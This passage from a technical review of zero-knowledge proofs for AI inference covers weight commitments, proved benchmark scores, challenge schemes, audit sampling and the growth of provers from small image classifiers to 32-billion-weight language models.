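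KZG, Pedersen and Hyrax would all fail against a large quantum computer, which could compute discrete logarithms and so open a commitment to false values. This wouldn't affect a customer who checks a proof today, but an archived proof would later convince people only if they could establish that it predates such computers.

### Hashes and error-correcting codes

Hash-based commitments don't need a secret or an elliptic curve. The prover first extends each row of weights with an error-correcting code. The row (5, 6) lies on the line 5 + X, and two more points on that line extend it to 5, 6, 7, 8. The row (7, 8) becomes 7, 8, 9, 10 in the same way. If someone changes a weight, at least three of the four numbers in its row change, so a few random checks are likely to find the difference.

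The prover then builds a Merkle tree by hashing each piece of the stretched data and combining the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, until only one is left. This last hash, called the root, is the commitment. The prover can later reveal any piece and show that it was in the committed data by supplying a few neighbouring hashes from the tree.

To open B at (4, 3), the prover sends the blended row (13, 14), which the verifier stretches to (13, 14, 15, 16). The verifier then asks for a random column of the stretched matrix. If it picks the third, the prover reveals 7 and 9. The verifier computes −3·7 + 4·9 = 15, which matches the third entry of the stretched row. Practical schemes use much longer codes and many more spot checks.

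Xia and colleagues describe hash-based schemes as plausibly safe against quantum computers. They proved the same transformer block with an elliptic-curve commitment and with Orion, a hash-based one. With Orion, proving time fell from about 14 seconds to 9 and checking time from about 6 seconds to 2.4, but the proof grew from 0.9 to 6.6 megabytes. The two versions used different fields, so the commitment doesn't explain the whole difference.

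Every column revealed in a spot check leaks information about the weights, which is a problem if they are secret. Solberg's Sable uses a plain Merkle root, which suits open weights because anyone can recompute it from the public file and see which model it represents. Versions of the commitment that hide the weights mix random numbers into the data, but a fixed supply of random numbers can protect only a limited number of openings. FlashProve's commitment serves at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which describes a system for commercial APIs, removes this limit by checking the columns inside a further proof, which keeps them private. Its stretched data takes 32 to 64 bytes per weight, or at least about 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion weights.

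### What committing and opening cost

Published commitment times differ in what they cover:

| Source | Committed data | Scheme and hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Yong | Weights of TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | KZG variant, CPU | 353 s |
| Lim and Yong | Weights of Llama-2-70B | KZG variant, CPU | 10,553 s |
| Liao and colleagues | Fine-tuning step, LLaMA-3.2 3B | Hyrax, GPU | 156 s |
| Liao and colleagues | Fine-tuning step, LLaMA-2 13B | Hyrax, GPU | 304 s |
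| Liao and colleagues | Fine-tuning step, OPT 13B | Hyrax, GPU | 554 s |
| Scheme cited by Xia and colleagues | 268 million values | Hash-based, CPU | 463 s, including one opening |

The fine-tuning figures include commitments to intermediate results, so they probably overstate the time needed to commit to the weights alone. The clearest figure for a large model is for Llama-2-70B. Committing to its weights took just under three hours, after two and a half hours to load them and convert them to integers. The 70 billion weights would fill 2.24 terabytes if they were all stored as field elements, so Lim and Yong's program converts one matrix at a time, commits to it and discards it. This kept memory use during the commitment stage to about 60 gigabytes.

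A few hours of setup per model version is little time for a developer who goes on to prove thousands of answers, but setup matters more for a single short proof. Xia and colleagues measured 295 to 460 seconds of one-off setup in DeepProve for a model with only 270 million weights, longer than the 270 seconds it took to prove a 64-token input.

The prover commits to the weights once but has to open the commitment for every proof. The time this takes hardly depends on the length of the text. In VeriLoRA, opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model and 12.4 seconds for a 13-billion-weight one. These times varied by less than 1% as Xia and colleagues raised the input from 64 to 2,048 tokens. Over the same range, the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds for the smaller model.

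This follows from how sumcheck works. More tokens add rows to the activation matrix A, but the weight matrix B stays the same size, and the proof still needs only one value of B's polynomial. In the 7-billion-weight model, opening the weights therefore takes about 0.18 seconds per token at 64 tokens and 0.006 at 2,048. These times are from fine-tuning, but proofs of inference open weights in the same way. When Lim and Yong doubled TinyLlama's context from 8 to 16 tokens, proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. Proving one long text, or several short ones together, takes much less time per token than proving short texts separately.

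### Linking the commitment to a general circuit

Sumcheck provers can check the weights against the published commitment directly, because their last claim about each weight matrix concerns the value of its polynomial at one point. General circuits such as Halo2's need another step because they spread the weights over many columns of a grid, mixed with other values. The proof commits to whole columns, so its commitments don't match the published one.

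An older method, Lunar, proves separately that each stretch of weights in the grid matches the published commitment, which takes 40 additional proofs for the image classifier MobileNet. Lycklama and colleagues' method, Artemis, copies the weights into additional columns in their published order, and the verifier then picks a random point. The circuit evaluates the polynomial whose coefficients are the weights at that point, using one multiplication and one addition per weight. For the weights 5, 6 and 7 and the point 2, it computes 7, then 7·2 + 6 = 20, then 20·2 + 5 = 45. Opening the published commitment at 2 also gives 45, so the weights almost certainly match.

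The prover has to commit to the copied weights before it learns the point. Otherwise it could use different weights and add a correction that makes the result equal 45. The prover also masks the result with a fresh random number in every proof, because the unmasked result would leak information about the weights. Lycklama and colleagues found this kind of leak in VerITAS, a system for proving how someone edited an image, although VerITAS is presented as zero-knowledge. EZKL omits the masking, so its link adds almost no overhead but is not zero-knowledge.

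For the image classifier VGG-16, Artemis reduced the slowdown caused by checking the commitment from 11.5 times to 1.1 times. Across all seven models, proving took at most 1.45 times as long as it did without the check. These models are tiny by current standards, but the check adds so little work per weight that it is unlikely to take up most of the proving time in larger ones.

### What the commitment fixes and what it reveals

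A commitment fixes exact integer values, so the developer has to publish a new one after fine-tuning the model or rounding its weights differently. With KZG or Pedersen, the developer can update the old commitment by adding a commitment to the difference, which is quick if only a few weights have changed. After a full retraining, the developer has to commit to all the weights again.

Anything outside the committed data can still change. Lim and Yong argue that a public registry would have to record the normalisation parameters, the version of the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the rule for picking tokens and the version of the proving software. Otherwise, a provider could alter the model's behaviour without changing the commitment. A commitment also binds particular weights but doesn't tie them to a product name, so someone has to vouch for that connection.

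In the standard setting, which *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes, the public architecture includes the layout and width of the layers, the number of attention heads, the method of encoding word positions and the type of normalisation. From these, anyone can calculate how many weights the model has. Developers of closed models often keep this number secret, so they may be reluctant to publish proofs even if the weights themselves stay secret. Competitors can also see from a new commitment that the developer has changed the model.

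Researchers have begun to hide the architecture too. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) started with convolutional networks, which many image classifiers use. Existing proofs for these networks reveal every layer. General circuits can conceal the design, but Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, explain that compiling networks with large matrices into such circuits takes too much memory to be practical. They propose constraints written directly in terms of matrices, which keep the proof short and the architecture hidden.

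## How do proofs of single answers add up to a proved benchmark score?

Once a developer has committed to its weights, it can prove that the model's answer to every question on a test came from the weights with that fingerprint. A benchmark proof is a package of these proofs that shows one committed model reached a stated score on a stated test.

Before 2024, researchers had proved accuracy only for particular kinds of model, such as the image classifiers covered by zkCNN. South and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the whole process for many kinds of model, from linear regression to a small transformer. Their design is still the natural starting point, although their measurements are outdated.

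### From a model file to a package of proofs

The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer compiles the model. The EZKL toolkit reads an ONNX file and produces a circuit with two keys. The prover needs the large proving key for every proof, and anyone can check the proofs with the small verification key.
2. The developer runs the model on the test set in the ordinary way and records each input and output.
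3. The developer converts each recorded pair to whole numbers and makes a proof for it, which includes a hash of the weights.
4. The developer aggregates the proofs into one package and publishes it.

The proved score is for the integer version of the model, and the conversion can change an output by a few per cent. Running the integer version takes little compute, so the developer can find out its score before generating any proofs. South and colleagues recommend adjusting the rounding until this version does well on the test set, but doing so fits the model slightly to the test.

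### Three ways to package the proofs

The simplest package is a compressed folder with all the proofs, the model's outputs and the verification key. Anyone can check the proofs and count the correct answers. They can also compute statistics the developer didn't report, such as the error rate for one group of people. But competitors get the outputs too and could train a copycat model on them.

An aggregate proof replaces the folder of single proofs with one proof that they are all valid. The prover makes it by running the verifier's checks inside another circuit, which can become very large. South and colleagues see little reason to publish a score this way, since the outputs remain public. They consider it more useful on a blockchain, where many computers repeat every check.

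A score-only proof uses a custom circuit that also grades the answers and reveals only the result, such as accuracy. The answers stay secret, but outsiders have to trust the grading code or audit it. The developer has to adapt the circuit to each new output format or measure of performance.

| Package | What the public sees | Cost beyond the single proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bundle | Every answer | Almost none |
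| Aggregate proof | Every answer, with one proof to check | A large circuit that checks all the proofs |
| Score-only proof | The score | The same kind of circuit, plus grading and an audit of the grading code |

All three packages hide the weights. For a small handwritten-digit classifier, a plain bundle covering the whole test set was under 100 megabytes.

Plain bundles are practical only if single proofs are quick to check. *Maverick* (2026) reports that one FlashProve proof takes about 21 seconds to check. Checking 1,000 one after another would take nearly six hours, so aggregation may be more attractive for large models than it was for the small models of 2024. Proof size is less of an obstacle, since the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) produces proofs that don't grow with the model.

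### A test with three questions

Suppose a test has three questions with options A to D, and the correct answers are B, D and A. A developer wants to prove, without revealing its model's answers, that the model gets at least two right.

The developer first publishes Com(W). The tester then publishes the test T, which contains the answer key and the exact token sequences x₁, x₂ and x₃ to feed into the model. T has to include the full prompts because a different instruction above a question can change the answer. It also needs a rule for reading the model's answer, which here is to take the letter with the highest probability.

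The model answers B, C and A. If we number the letters from 1 to 4, its answers are y = (2, 3, 1) and the key is k = (2, 4, 1). The developer makes three proofs, π₁, π₂ and π₃, where πᵢ shows that the committed weights produce yᵢ on xᵢ. With a plain bundle, the developer would publish these, and the verifier would check them, compare the answers with the key and count two correct.

To hide the answers, the developer makes them and their proofs part of the witness of another circuit. This circuit checks the three proofs and gives each question a mark bᵢ, which must be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With dᵢ = yᵢ − kᵢ and a helper number mᵢ that the prover supplies, two equations are enough:

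bᵢ · dᵢ = 0

bᵢ + dᵢ · mᵢ = 1

For a correct answer dᵢ is 0, so the second equation forces the mark to be 1. For a wrong answer dᵢ isn't 0, so the first equation forces the mark to be 0. The prover can then satisfy the second by choosing the mᵢ that gives 1 when multiplied by dᵢ. Modulo 101, as in the earlier examples, the numbers are:

| Question | Key k | Answer y | d = y − k | Helper m | Mark b |
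|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 = 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the developer tried to claim a mark of 1 for question 2, the first equation would give 100 instead of 0.

What remains is the final inequality:

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≥ 2

Numbers that wrap around have no natural order, so to test whether the sum is at least 2, the circuit subtracts 2 and checks that the result is 0 or 1. Here it is 0. With only one correct answer it would be −1, which is 100 modulo 101, and the check would fail. The verifier learns that the committed model got at least two answers right, but not which ones or whether it got all three.

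The statement covers all of T and a single Com(W), so the developer can't drop question 2 or have a different model answer it.

### What it cost in 2024

South and colleagues measured the cost of proving one run of each model. For a language model, one run produces one token.

| Model | Weights | Constraints | Proving time | Checking time | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN (image classifier) | 19,800 | 35,840 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
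| LSTM (older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 495,700 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| VAE decoder (image generator) | 1,065,000 | 2,016,600 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (small transformer) | 250,000 | 9,398,900 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

Proving time depends on the number of constraints, which follows the number of operations more closely than the number of weights. nanoGPT has a quarter of the image generator's weights but took about twenty times as long to prove.

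Proving a benchmark score takes roughly the proving time for one run multiplied by the number of runs. The small CNN would need about nine hours for the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. nanoGPT needed 46 minutes for a single token, so an answer of 100 tokens would take more than three days if one machine proved the tokens in turn. South and colleagues found that memory limited them more than time did, because the machine has to hold the proving key. Their machine had 1 terabyte of memory and no GPU.

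### Tying later answers to the tested model

To connect a later answer to a benchmark proof, the provider proves that answer with the same keys and fingerprint.

"Predict, then prove" spares the customer the wait, because recording the witness takes far less time than making the proof. It also lets different machines prove different tokens at once, because the provider has the witness for every token by the time the model has finished a reply.

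The provider can avoid far more proving work by proving only the answers that somebody challenges. In the challenge scheme, a customer who received the answer y\* to the input x\* demands a proof that the tested weights produce y\* on x\*. If the provider can't supply one, it loses the challenge. Customers can challenge at random or when an answer looks suspicious. A proof covers only the challenged answer, but the provider doesn't know in advance which answers it will have to prove.

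To fund the proofs, South and colleagues suggest that the customer could pay c for each challenge and receive a reward if the provider fails it, with a contract or money in escrow to enforce payment. For random challenges with probability p, they propose a reward of c/p. This covers the customer's costs only if the provider cheats often enough. Suppose a challenge costs $1 and customers challenge 1% of answers, so the reward is $100, and every answer from a swapped model fails its challenge. If the provider swaps models on 5% of answers, a challenge returns $5 on average. If it swaps on 0.5%, a challenge returns 50 cents on average, which is less than it costs.

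A proof made afterwards shows that the provider has the tested model and that this model produces y\* from x\*. As South and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the tested model produced the answer the customer originally received.

This matters most when there are few possible answers. If a classifier that takes less compute agrees with the tested one 95% of the time, the provider can serve its answers and run the tested one only to pass challenges. Only challenges on the other 5% of answers can expose the substitution. Two language models rarely agree on every word of a long reply, so substitution is much harder to hide there, unless the provider can try many random seeds until the tested model produces the reply already sent.

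Customers or civil liberties groups could also challenge the benchmark result by supplying a new test set, for example after someone discovers a bias that the original test missed. The provider would then have to prove every answer on the new set, which would take about as much computation as the first benchmark proof.

### Long answers and their graders

Multiple-choice tests suit these proofs because each answer is a single token, and grading only requires comparing it with the answer key. But many language model tests require long answers. South and colleagues needed one proof per token, while newer systems such as DeepProve can prove a finished reply in one pass.

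Grading can be harder to prove than the answer. In HumanEval, a programming test, the model writes code and the grader runs it. South and colleagues tried nanoGPT on a sample of this test. Grading is easy with a plain bundle, because the verifier can check that the committed model wrote the code and then run it themselves. A score-only proof would have to show that the tokens follow one another in the right order and that the program gives the right results, so the circuit would have to cover the execution of whatever program the model wrote.

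Some tests use a second model as the grader. A benchmark proof then needs a commitment to the grader's weights and a proof of each grade, and the graded text must be the text that the tested model produced. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built the grading part of such a proof for reward models, which score other models' replies. For graders with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, a proof took 50 to 206 seconds to make and 2 to 5 seconds to check.

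*VRMaaS* also tested what happens when someone changes the details that accompany a valid proof of a grade, such as which request or model the proof belongs to. An ordinary proof of inference, wrapped for checking on a blockchain, stayed valid after six kinds of substitution. *VRMaaS* ties these details to the proof and rejected every substitution tested.

The proof doesn't yet tie the grade to the answer's text, because it starts after the grader has split the text into tokens and looked up the numbers that represent them. A dishonest developer could therefore give the grader a better answer than the one its model wrote. A benchmark proof would have to cover the splitting and lookup too. Rounding also introduces errors. The integer versions of the graders agreed with the originals on 93.5% to 99% of comparisons between two replies, so if two models have nearly the same score, rounding could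 change which one comes out ahead.

### Keeping the questions secret

Evaluators often keep test questions private so that developers can't train on them. A score-only proof can hide the questions from the public. The test's owner publishes a commitment Com(T), and the circuit takes the questions and the answer key from the committed test. Without this commitment, the developer could replace hard questions or change the key to match its model's answers.

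South and colleagues suggest that a regulator could maintain such a test, or a company could use one to show that its successive models are improving. A score means little by itself if readers don't know what is in the test, so they propose separate proofs about the test's contents, tied to the same commitment.

However, the developer still sees the questions, because it needs them to run the model and make the proof. Evaluators who want to reuse secret questions need another technique. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino (2025) propose using trusted hardware, which encrypts its memory and signs a record of the software it is running. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test, and neither sees what the other supplied.

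In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed commercial model from Google DeepMind. They ran private prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud, and a second private set with Singapore's AI safety institute. They reported less than 5% additional computation, far less than any proof of inference requires. However, the evaluators had to rely on the chip makers' security and assume that the chip makers and the cloud provider wouldn't collude. In this pilot, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, so it had more reason to interfere than a neutral host would.

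### Committing before the questions arrive

The developer has to commit to the model before seeing the test. Otherwise the developer can choose weights that do well on those questions and badly on others. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined nine earlier schemes for proving accuracy, fairness or privacy and found six at least partly vulnerable to developers who tailor their training data to the audit.

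The developer first commits to the weights. The auditor then draws n random questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the weights can't depend on the draw, the score is a fair estimate of how the model performs on questions of that kind.

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and allows a margin δ. The auditor accepts if the error rate on the test is at most t + δ. A model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ then passes with a probability of at most

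2 · e^(−2nδ²)

The same bound applies to the opposite mistake, rejecting a model whose true error rate is at most t. With 10,000 questions and a margin of 2 percentage points, the exponent is −8 and the bound is about 0.0007. Keeping the same bound with a margin of 1 point requires 40,000 questions.

Many benchmarks are much smaller. With 500 questions, the same bound requires a margin of about 9 points. An auditor who wanted an error rate of 10% would have to accept up to 19% wrong answers, and a model with a true error rate of 19% would pass about half the time. A proof shows that the score was computed correctly, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. The auditor also needs new questions for each audit, because the developer has seen the old ones.

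### Proving a loss instead of a score

*zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, applies this order of events to language models. It proves how a finished checkpoint (a saved set of weights) performs on texts that an auditor chooses. It doesn't prove how the developer trained the model, although its name refers to proofs of training.

The auditor first picks a formula, called the objective, that turns the model's predictions into one number, and sets a range of acceptable values. The developer then fixes the circuit and commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the texts only after this commitment. The developer runs the model on them and proves the resulting value, and the auditor accepts if the proof is valid and the value lies in the range.

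The default objective is the loss, which measures how well the model predicts each next token:

v = −Σ log p(correct token)

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The loss is then 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08, or 1.04 per token. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. To illustrate how an auditor might set the range, *zkLLMPoT* cites earlier work in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could set the limit between those values to check a developer's claim to have specialised a model in this way.

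Loss is easier to prove than a score on long answers because the model doesn't have to generate anything, and one pass over an existing text gives all the probabilities. But a model can predict text well without answering questions correctly, so loss is not a substitute for a benchmark score. To get closer to common tests, the auditor can measure how much probability the model gives to the correct labels, compare its loss on texts about two groups of people, or check its predictions on a set of requests it should refuse. Changing the objective adds little computation to the proof as long as one pass over the text is enough.

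The measurements cover texts of 512 tokens on an A100 GPU:

| Model size | Committing to the weights, once | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 138–206 s | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s |
| 13 billion weights | About half an hour | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

The half hour is an estimate from the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. Proving time grows more slowly than model size. The largest model is 104 times the size of the smallest, which has 125 million weights, but proving took only 8.3 times as long. In the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, softmax took more than half of the proving time, and the time it needs depends on the length of the text and the number of attention heads.

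*zkLLMPoT* gets these figures by adding up separate benchmarks of the main operations, including matrix products, normalisation, activation functions and softmax, rather than by timing complete proofs. The benchmarks used synthetic numbers in grids of the same dimensions as those in real models, and some of the figures for non-linear functions are interpolated. The 131 seconds is therefore an estimate of how long the main operations take when proving a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, an audit with 10,000 texts of this length would take about 15 days on one such GPU.

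### Fairness, calibration and frontier benchmarks

Researchers have also proved properties other than accuracy, such as fairness. The obvious way to prove fairness is to prove a model's decisions on a test set and compare the results for two groups. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that this would take about four days for an image classifier with 62,000 weights, even with a scheme that cut the number of decisions from a million to 7,600.

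*FairZK* proves an upper limit on how much a network's rate of yes decisions can differ between groups, without using a test set. It uses the weights and summary statistics, such as each group's average income, to calculate how much the network could amplify differences between the groups. The limit holds for any population with those statistics. The proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million weights. The method covers simple networks that make yes-or-no decisions, so it can't replace running a language model on a test set.

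*Confidential Guardian* (2025) proves calibration, meaning that a model reporting 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. The proof can expose a provider that deliberately makes its model report too little confidence. The provider commits to the model and a reference data set, proves each prediction, and groups the predictions by confidence. The circuit compares confidence with accuracy in each group and alerts the auditor if the difference exceeds a public limit.

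Nobody appears to have published a zero-knowledge proof of a frontier model's score on a standard benchmark.

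## How did the proved models grow from small classifiers to 31 billion parameters?

In 2021 researchers proved a run of an image classifier with 15 million weights, also called parameters. In August 2026 the startup Attestable reported proofs for a language model with 31 billion, about two thousand times as many. By November a public prover had handled a model with 32.5 billion. Anthropic had also proved answers from a model with 400 billion by then, although that model uses only a small fraction of them for each token.

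These records are hard to compare, because one proof may cover part of a layer, one pass through the model or a finished answer.

### Image classifiers, 2021 to 2023

In 2021, the system *zkCNN* proved VGG16, an image classifier that consists mostly of convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across a picture and computes a sum of products at every position. zkCNN uses a form of sumcheck designed for convolutions and for the Fourier transform, a standard shortcut for computing them. For large inputs, proving a convolution adds less work than computing it. The designers estimated that zkCNN was 1,264 times faster than vCNN, an earlier system.

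Proofs at that time covered thumbnail-sized pictures. The next step, in 2022, was MobileNet v2 on full-size photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes a proof for a version whose top five predictions included the right label for 79% of images. The proof used the general-purpose system Halo2. Each layer normally rescales its results by its own factor, and each factor would need its own lookup table. Using the same divisor in every layer let them all share one table, which more than halved the computation and could reduce accuracy by as little as 0.1%. Checking a proof took 1 to 10 seconds.

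In January 2023 it was unclear which kind of proof system would suit neural networks best. In *The Cost of Intelligence*, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023) ran the same small networks through six proof systems, including Halo2 and zkCNN's method, and compared time and memory. In one example, running a network took 0.008 seconds and proving it with zkCNN's method took 0.6 seconds. They described this as a blowup of about 1,000 times, but the IT company noze points out in its review, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, that the ratio of the two times is 75. *The Cost of Intelligence* ends by arguing for a prover built specifically for machine learning.

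### Thirteen billion weights on one GPU

ZKML, a compiler that turns models into Halo2 circuits, proved GPT-2 in 2024. In tests by Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), it ran out of memory on models larger than the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2. Their system, zkLLM, proved models with up to 13 billion weights. In the same year, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one token from a transformer with 250,000 weights.

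zkLLM could handle such large models partly because it was designed for GPUs, which are fast only when thousands of calculations can run side by side. Halo2 and similar systems encode data as polynomials in one variable, and Sun and colleagues argue that this forces the prover to do much of its work in sequence. Sumcheck uses polynomials in many variables, and its work splits easily. They added a lookup argument that splits in the same way, so the non-linear functions could run on the GPU too.

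Softmax needed a further change because its inputs arrive with a scale factor of 2^64, which makes their range far too large for one table. zkLLM cuts each input into five pieces and uses a table with 65,536 rows for each piece. The result is approximate, so the verifier has to tolerate some error in the total of each softmax. Sun and colleagues put this error at about 1% and compare it to the rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. Converting LLaMA-2-13B to integers raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only slightly, from 6.520 to 6.528.

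Proving one pass of this model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU, after a one-off 986 seconds to commit to the weights. Proving time grew more slowly than model size. In the OPT family, it rose about tenfold, from 74 to 713 seconds, as the number of weights rose about a hundredfold, from 125 million to 13 billion.

Xia and colleagues later ran the public release of zkLLM on a 7-billion-weight model and measured 47.8 seconds per layer. All 32 layers would therefore take 25.5 minutes, about two and a half times the 620 seconds that Sun and colleagues reported for a model of that size. The rerun used a slower version of the A100 and code that had since been reorganised, so the published times look right to within a small factor. What those proofs establish is less certain. Gailly and colleagues write that zkLLM covers only certain components of inference, such as softmax, whereas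 its designers describe a proof of the entire process. The release that Xia and colleagues tested also did not tie the weights' values to the claim.

### Faster proofs of smaller pieces

Several systems published in 2025 and 2026 proved less at a time than zkLLM had, but did so faster or in a more convenient form. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) merged the constraints of neighbouring non-linear steps and rearranged the circuit so that more of it could run in parallel. It proved GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in 21.8 seconds on an ordinary 16-core processor, and was 185 times faster than ZKML.

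Researchers disagree about how many tokens zkGPT's 21.8-second run covered. Xia and colleagues infer from the matrix dimensions that the input was 32 tokens, which gives 0.68 seconds per token. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, which would make it 21.8 seconds per token. Their system, DeepProve, proves GPT-2 at 174 tokens per minute. That is about 63 times zkGPT's rate if zkGPT's run covered one token, but only about twice its rate if the run covered 32.

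zkPyTorch, a compiler for models written in the PyTorch library, gives a measure of progress since 2021. Its designers report 2.2 seconds for one image on VGG16, compared with zkCNN's 88 seconds. They also report 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B. Both figures are for a single processor core. noze notes that the paper describes no experimental set-up and calculates that a 1,000-token answer would take more than 41 hours at that rate.

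Other designs divide the proof into reusable parts. ZK-DeepSeek, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, proves components such as matrix products and normalisation separately, then combines those proofs into a single proof of constant size. The method needs no secret setup. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also breaks inference into standard operations, each with a non-interactive proof. Developers can assemble these operations for different architectures.

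*NANOZK* proves each layer separately, with one proof for attention, which mixes information between tokens, and another for the feed-forward part, which processes each token alone. Each proof is smaller than 4 kilobytes, whatever the model's width (the number of values that represent each token). In the paper's comparison, EZKL's single proof grew to over 14 megabytes at a width of 512, and EZKL then ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine.

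The feed-forward proof takes about 6.3 seconds at every width tested, because the circuit always has 2^17 rows, even when a small model leaves many of them empty. According to noze, the proving time for attention rose from 0.9 seconds at a width of 16 to 184 seconds at a width of 256. *NANOZK* measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, and GPT-2 has a width of 768, so the paper's figure of about 68 seconds for a GPT-2 layer is a projection. The verifier also has to check every layer before relying on the answer, because a proof of one layer doesn't cover the others.

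### From one pass to a whole answer

To prove a whole answer rather than a single pass through the model, a proof must also show that each token follows from the prediction before it and that the answer ended where the model ended it. Solberg includes the stopping rule in Sable's claim because without it, a provider could cut a valid answer short and the shortened answer would still count as valid.

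Proving a separate pass for every token quickly becomes impractical. If each pass took zkLLM's 803 seconds, a 500-token answer would take four and a half days. Gailly and colleagues considered putting the whole generation process into the circuit, but the circuit would then grow with the square of the text's length or have to simulate a computer's memory. DeepProve proves a single pass over the finished sequence. It reached 86 tokens per minute on the 270-million-weight Gemma 3, and checking took 1 to 3.7 seconds. zkAgent, another 2026 system, also proves a finished transcript and takes about 0.3 seconds per generated token for GPT-2.

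DeepProve is one of the few systems whose speed outsiders have reproduced. With a 512-token input on 24 processor threads, Xia and colleagues measured 57 tokens per minute, close to the published 64 for the same setting. But DeepProve's timer starts only after the program has run the integer model and recorded the witness. That step took two-thirds of the rerun's 1,615 seconds, and including it lowers the rate to 19 tokens per minute.

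### Attestable's 31 billion and Sable's 32.5 billion

Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had solved practical zero-knowledge proofs. It tested its prover on Google's Gemma 4 31B, and noze collected the following figures from the company's technical post. On one H100 GPU, the prover handled a single 16,000-token sequence at 53 tokens per second, which takes about five minutes, and a batch of four 4,000-token sequences at 77 tokens per second. The proofs were 4.35 to 7.92 megabytes, and a processor checked them in 157 to 648 milliseconds.

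The company calls these alpha results. The prover computes matrix products in 8-bit integers but proves the non-linear functions in floating point. It handles at most 16,000 tokens, one-sixteenth of Gemma 4's context window. As noze points out, Attestable had not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis, so nobody outside the company could assess its claim of 100-bit security. As of 12 August, the company also had not released a program that would let others repeat the tests.

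Sable, a public program, provides an indirect check on Attestable's speed. Solberg tested it on Qwen2.5-32B with sequences of nearly the same lengths as Attestable's. One sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds (41 tokens per second), and four of 4,096 took 253 seconds (65 tokens per second). Sable thus reached about four-fifths of Attestable's speed on a slightly larger model, though on a different GPU. This makes Attestable's reported speeds plausible, but the comparison doesn't test whether its proofs are sound or whether they hide the weights.

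Sable's proofs for these two tests are far larger, at 239 and 346 megabytes. A prover can shrink a proof by making a second, smaller proof that the first one passes its checks. Solberg has built only part of this method for Sable and estimates that the first of these extra proofs would add about 10% to the proving time. Attestable's small proofs are therefore compatible with its speed.

Solberg puts Sable's proving time per weight and token at 1/40 to 1/64 of zkLLM's. Some of the speedup comes from Sable's GPU, which has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as zkLLM's A100. Much of the rest probably comes from the arithmetic, since Sable uses 31-bit numbers and zkLLM uses numbers of about 256 bits.

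Software engineering also made Sable much faster. Early versions often left the GPU idle while it waited for the main processor. Removing those pauses cut the time for an eight-layer test from about 23 to 16 seconds. Most layers of a transformer need the same sequence of GPU operations, so Sable records the sequence once and replays it for the others. This cut the time for the full 64-layer model from 134 to 101 seconds, and later improvements brought it to 92.5.

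### The record so far

The main timed results are:

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN (2021) | VGG16, 15 million weights | One image | CPU | 88 s | 341 KB | 0.06 s |
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2-13B | One pass, 2,048 tokens | A100 | 803 s | 188 KB | 4.0 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | One pass, probably 32 tokens | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | – | – |
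| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama-3 8B | One token | One CPU core | 150 s | – | – |
| NANOZK (2026) | Widths 64 to 768 | Feed-forward part of one layer | CPU | 6.3 s | Under 4 KB | 0.02 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | Whole answer | CPU server | 0.7 s per token | 13–18 MB | 1–3.7 s |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | Whole answer, 512 tokens | CPU server | 0.3 s per token | – | – |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | Sequence of up to 16,000 tokens | H100 | 0.02 s per token | 4–8 MB | 0.2–0.6 s |
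| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | Prompt and whole answer, 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 346 MB | 40 s |

The word "zero-knowledge" in a system's name or publicity needs checking too. Sable omits zero knowledge, as Solberg states. The proof that zkLLM hides the weights assumes the prover uses masked versions of sumcheck and the commitments, so a program without those masks wouldn't have this property. Attestable describes its proofs as zero-knowledge, but it demonstrated them on a model whose weights anyone can download.

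### A rough common measure

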